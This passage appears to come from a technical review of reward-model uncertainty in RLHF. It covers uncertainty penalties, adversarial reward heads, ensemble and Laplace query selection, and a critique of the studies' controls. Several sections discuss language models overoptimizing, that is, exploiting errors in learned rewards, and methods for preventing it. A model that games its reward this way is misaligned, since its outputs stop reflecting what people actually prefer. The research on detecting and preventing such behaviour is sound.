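Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response in training pair $i$, and $b$ sets the width. The researchers derive the formula as a bound on the reward's error, apart from a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network.

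The formula looks like a last-layer Laplace approximation, but it adds up the features of individual responses instead of their differences, so it treats each response as if somebody had rated it directly. Suppose that in 100 training pairs both responses are lists, and that one feature equals 1 for lists and 0 otherwise. These comparisons don't show whether people like lists, so with $\lambda=1$ a Laplace approximation leaves the standard deviation of this feature's weight at 1. If we ignore the other features, the formula gives $1/\sqrt{201}$, about 0.07, before multiplying by $b$. The formula measures how common a feature was in training, and a feature can be common even when the comparisons don't determine its effect on the reward.

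The researchers used this uncertainty in two ways, with language and reward models of 7 billion parameters. The simpler one subtracts a penalty from the reward of each response. The adversarial one looks for the worst head within a confidence region around the trained head $\hat\theta$, and trains the language model against that head. It also compares the language model's responses with a set of reference responses, such as good human-written answers. If $g$ is the difference between the average features of the two sets, the worst case is

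$$\hat\theta^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The adversarial method follows the earlier advice to measure uncertainty on differences. It penalizes the uncertainty of an average difference instead of the uncertainty of each score. Suppose half of the responses have features $(1,1)$ and half have $(1,-1)$, with $M=I$ and $b=1$. The average penalty per response is 1.41. The penalty for the average features, $(1,0)$, is only 1, because an error in the second weight raises half of the scores and lowers the other half. If the reference responses also average $(1,0)$, the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that the adversarial method is less pessimistic in general.

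The reward models were trained on human preferences, and GPT-4 and human labellers judged the resulting language models. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Assistant answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per response against no penalty | 33.5 to 27.0 | 50 to 30 |
| Adversarial method against no penalty | 31.0 to 20.0 | 75 to 18 |
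| Adversarial method against no penalty, both with references | 35.5 to 25.0 | 55 to 39 |
| Adversarial method with references against without | 36.5 to 30.5 | 74 to 17 |

The first row is the best test of the penalty because both language models were trained with the same reward model. The steps between the percentages suggest that the evaluation used 200 prompts for assistant answers and 100 for summaries. If so, the 6.5-point lead on assistant answers is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 5.5 points, and the 20-point lead on summaries is a little over two standard errors. On summaries, the adversarial method's lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when the baseline also has the reference responses, so much of its advantage comes from them.

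In a separate test with a gold reward, the adversarial method avoided overoptimization, and its language model stayed close to the original. A stronger divergence penalty would also have kept it close. The comparisons in the table use a single baseline without a spread penalty rather than a range of divergence weights, so they can't show whether using the uncertainty worked better than a well-tuned divergence penalty.

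The penalty per response also beat a penalty based on the ensemble of three smaller models described earlier, by 64 to 26 on summaries. This is again weak evidence about the spread, because the models differed in size.

### When pessimism removes the signal

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) tests pessimism against a different use of the same uncertainty. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on maths problems with eight artificial judges. Each judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer that matches its target and 0 to any other, but only six, three or one of the eight judges have the correct target, depending on the setup.

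One method samples several answers at a time. It takes the highest reward each judge gives to any answer in the group, and trains the language model to increase the average of these maxima. A group can therefore do well by including several answers that might be right. This method was more robust to wrong judges than training on the average reward, the minimum, or the average minus the standard deviation.

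The pessimistic methods struggle because of how they combine the judges' rewards, which are each 0 or 1. If even one judge is wrong, no answer satisfies all eight, so the minimum is zero for every answer and there is nothing to learn from. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives a negative score to any answer accepted by at least one judge but fewer than half. For example, if three judges are correct, the right answer has an average reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Its score is therefore −0.11, which is lower than the zero given to an answer that every judge rejects.

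The judges are constructed, so the experiment doesn't test how good any trained ensemble's spread is. But it shows that a penalty can fail even when the disagreement correctly reflects an uncertain reward.

### The missing control

None of these studies reports the most useful control, which would be a penalty of the same average size that contains no information about individual errors.

| Study | Same rewards without the penalty | General caution varied | Uninformative penalty |
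|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Yes, the ensemble mean | Yes, both *n* and the divergence weight | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, for one model and for the ensemble mean | Yes, *n* | No |
| Lightweight uncertainty | Yes, the same single reward model | Not in the comparisons between language models | No |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Yes, the average of the judges | Not in the comparison of pessimistic methods | No |

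Researchers could add this control to best-of-n without training anything new, because they already have a score, a spread and a gold reward for each of the 12,500 responses to a prompt. They could sort the responses by score, divide them into narrow groups, and replace each response's spread with the average spread of its group. The new penalty would have the same average size at every score level, but it wouldn't vary within a group. If selection with the original spread led to a higher gold reward, the spread would contain information beyond the score. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from avoiding extreme scores.

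The same replacement works in reinforcement learning, but the groups should also account for response length and divergence from the original model, since the spread may depend on these too. Randomly swapping the spreads within each group would be a worse control because it makes the gradients noisier. The noise averages out over many training steps, but it could slow training and make the original spread look better than it is.

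This control doesn't test the size of the spread. Testing the size would require setting $\lambda$ or $\kappa$ in advance, for instance with the shrinkage formula from the example of responses A and B, and checking whether any other value does better.

### Choosing which responses people compare

When a learner uses its uncertainty to choose questions, it doesn't penalize anything, so caution can't explain any benefit. In the control tasks described earlier, choosing questions by disagreement helped in some cases and hurt in others, and Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit for summaries. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reported a much better result in 2024. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained ten small networks on frozen features from the language model Gemini Nano, pulling each network toward its own random starting weights. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro stood in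 for the human labeller.

For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and the learner chose two for comparison in one of four ways:

- Passive choice takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann choice uses a single reward network and picks high-scoring responses with higher probability.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ten networks.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite response, then draws networks again until one has a different favourite.

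The researchers scored each learner by using its reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses and comparing that pick with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best across five random seeds. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what passive choice achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it also selects pairs in which both responses are clearly poor.

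Passive choice is a weak baseline for measuring the value of uncertainty, because the test depends on ranking the best few of 100 responses and random pairs rarely contain those. Boltzmann choice is a better control because it also concentrates on high-scoring responses. It is equivalent to adding independent random noise of a fixed size to every score and taking the top two. The noise is equally large for well-understood and poorly understood responses, so Boltzmann choice is close to the uninformative control that the penalty studies lack. Double Thompson sampling did much better than Boltzmann choice, even though the researchers tuned the amount of noise.

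Boltzmann choice still differed from double Thompson sampling in using one network rather than ten. Averaging probably explains little of the gap, because after 40,000 labels the single network and the ensemble predicted individual comparisons about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting two comparisons jointly, and joint predictions depend on the variation between its members. This is stronger evidence that the spread is informative than any of the penalty experiments provides.

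This result doesn't show that the spread is the right size. A single network has no spread, so it is easy to beat on joint predictions, and the researchers chose learning rates using the same joint-prediction score. They also tuned a scale factor that controls how much the ensemble members differ. The networks trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons, while a posterior would use all of them.

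The results may differ from Gleave and Irving's because the learners had different questions to choose from. Theirs could only pick from existing pairs, whereas this one chose among new responses and had to identify the best of them. Randomized starting weights may also have given a better spread than fine-tuned copies of one model, but no experiment has varied only the starting weights.

### Last-layer Laplace and larger experiments

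Cercola and colleagues used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which pairs of responses to compare, and used another reward model, PairRM, to label them. The learner draws one set of head weights from the Laplace posterior and takes the response that scores highest under those weights. It then picks a second response by a mixture of two rules. One favours other strong responses, and the other favours the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome. The baseline compares two responses drawn at random from the language model.

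| Labels | Random pairs | Strong rivals only | Even mixture | Uncertain rivals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 63.5% | 61.6% | 58.7% |

Each entry is the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly. Cercola and colleagues compare accuracy at equal numbers of labels, so they don't report how many fewer labels a language model would need. With 1,400 labels, the choice of rival made almost no difference. With 3,500, the rule that relies least on uncertainty did best, and they attribute this to exploration being less useful once the reward model is accurate. The baseline was slightly less accurate with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that these results are noisy.

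The experiment has no equivalent of Boltzmann choice. A learner that used only the trained head's scores, with no posterior, to choose strong responses to compare might do just as well. The Laplace approximation also covers only the head, while training changed about 6 million weights in the last two layers. Its spread therefore leaves out most of what the labels could have changed.

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues published *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a larger follow-up to the Gemini experiments. They trained Gemma language models, updating both the reward model and the language model as new choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. It again needed at least 90% fewer labels, but it trained the language model by reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier experiments used best-of-n selection.

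Asghari and colleagues credit the saving to the combination of a network that models reward uncertainty, questions chosen to be informative, and a small positive amount added to each training signal. The saving therefore doesn't measure what the spread alone contributes. Their baseline also collects all its labels in advance, which the earlier Pong experiment showed can hurt by itself. They expect a million labels to match a billion with ordinary training, but this thousandfold saving is an extrapolation.

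### Penalties and queries for demonstrations

The penalty results may carry over poorly to rewards learned from demonstrations. In the language experiments, the reward model finishes training before the language model starts to exploit its mistakes. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward and the policy change together, so when the policy exploits a state, the next update lowers that state's reward. Overoptimization should therefore appear mainly when somebody holds the learned reward fixed and trains a new policy in a changed environment, so spread penalties are best tested there.

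Querying is easier to transfer, because a learner can ask for a demonstration from a chosen starting state. Brown, Cui and Niekum's active method already does this with samples from a posterior. Replacing only those samples with an ensemble, which takes less computation, would show how many more demonstrations the learner then needs.
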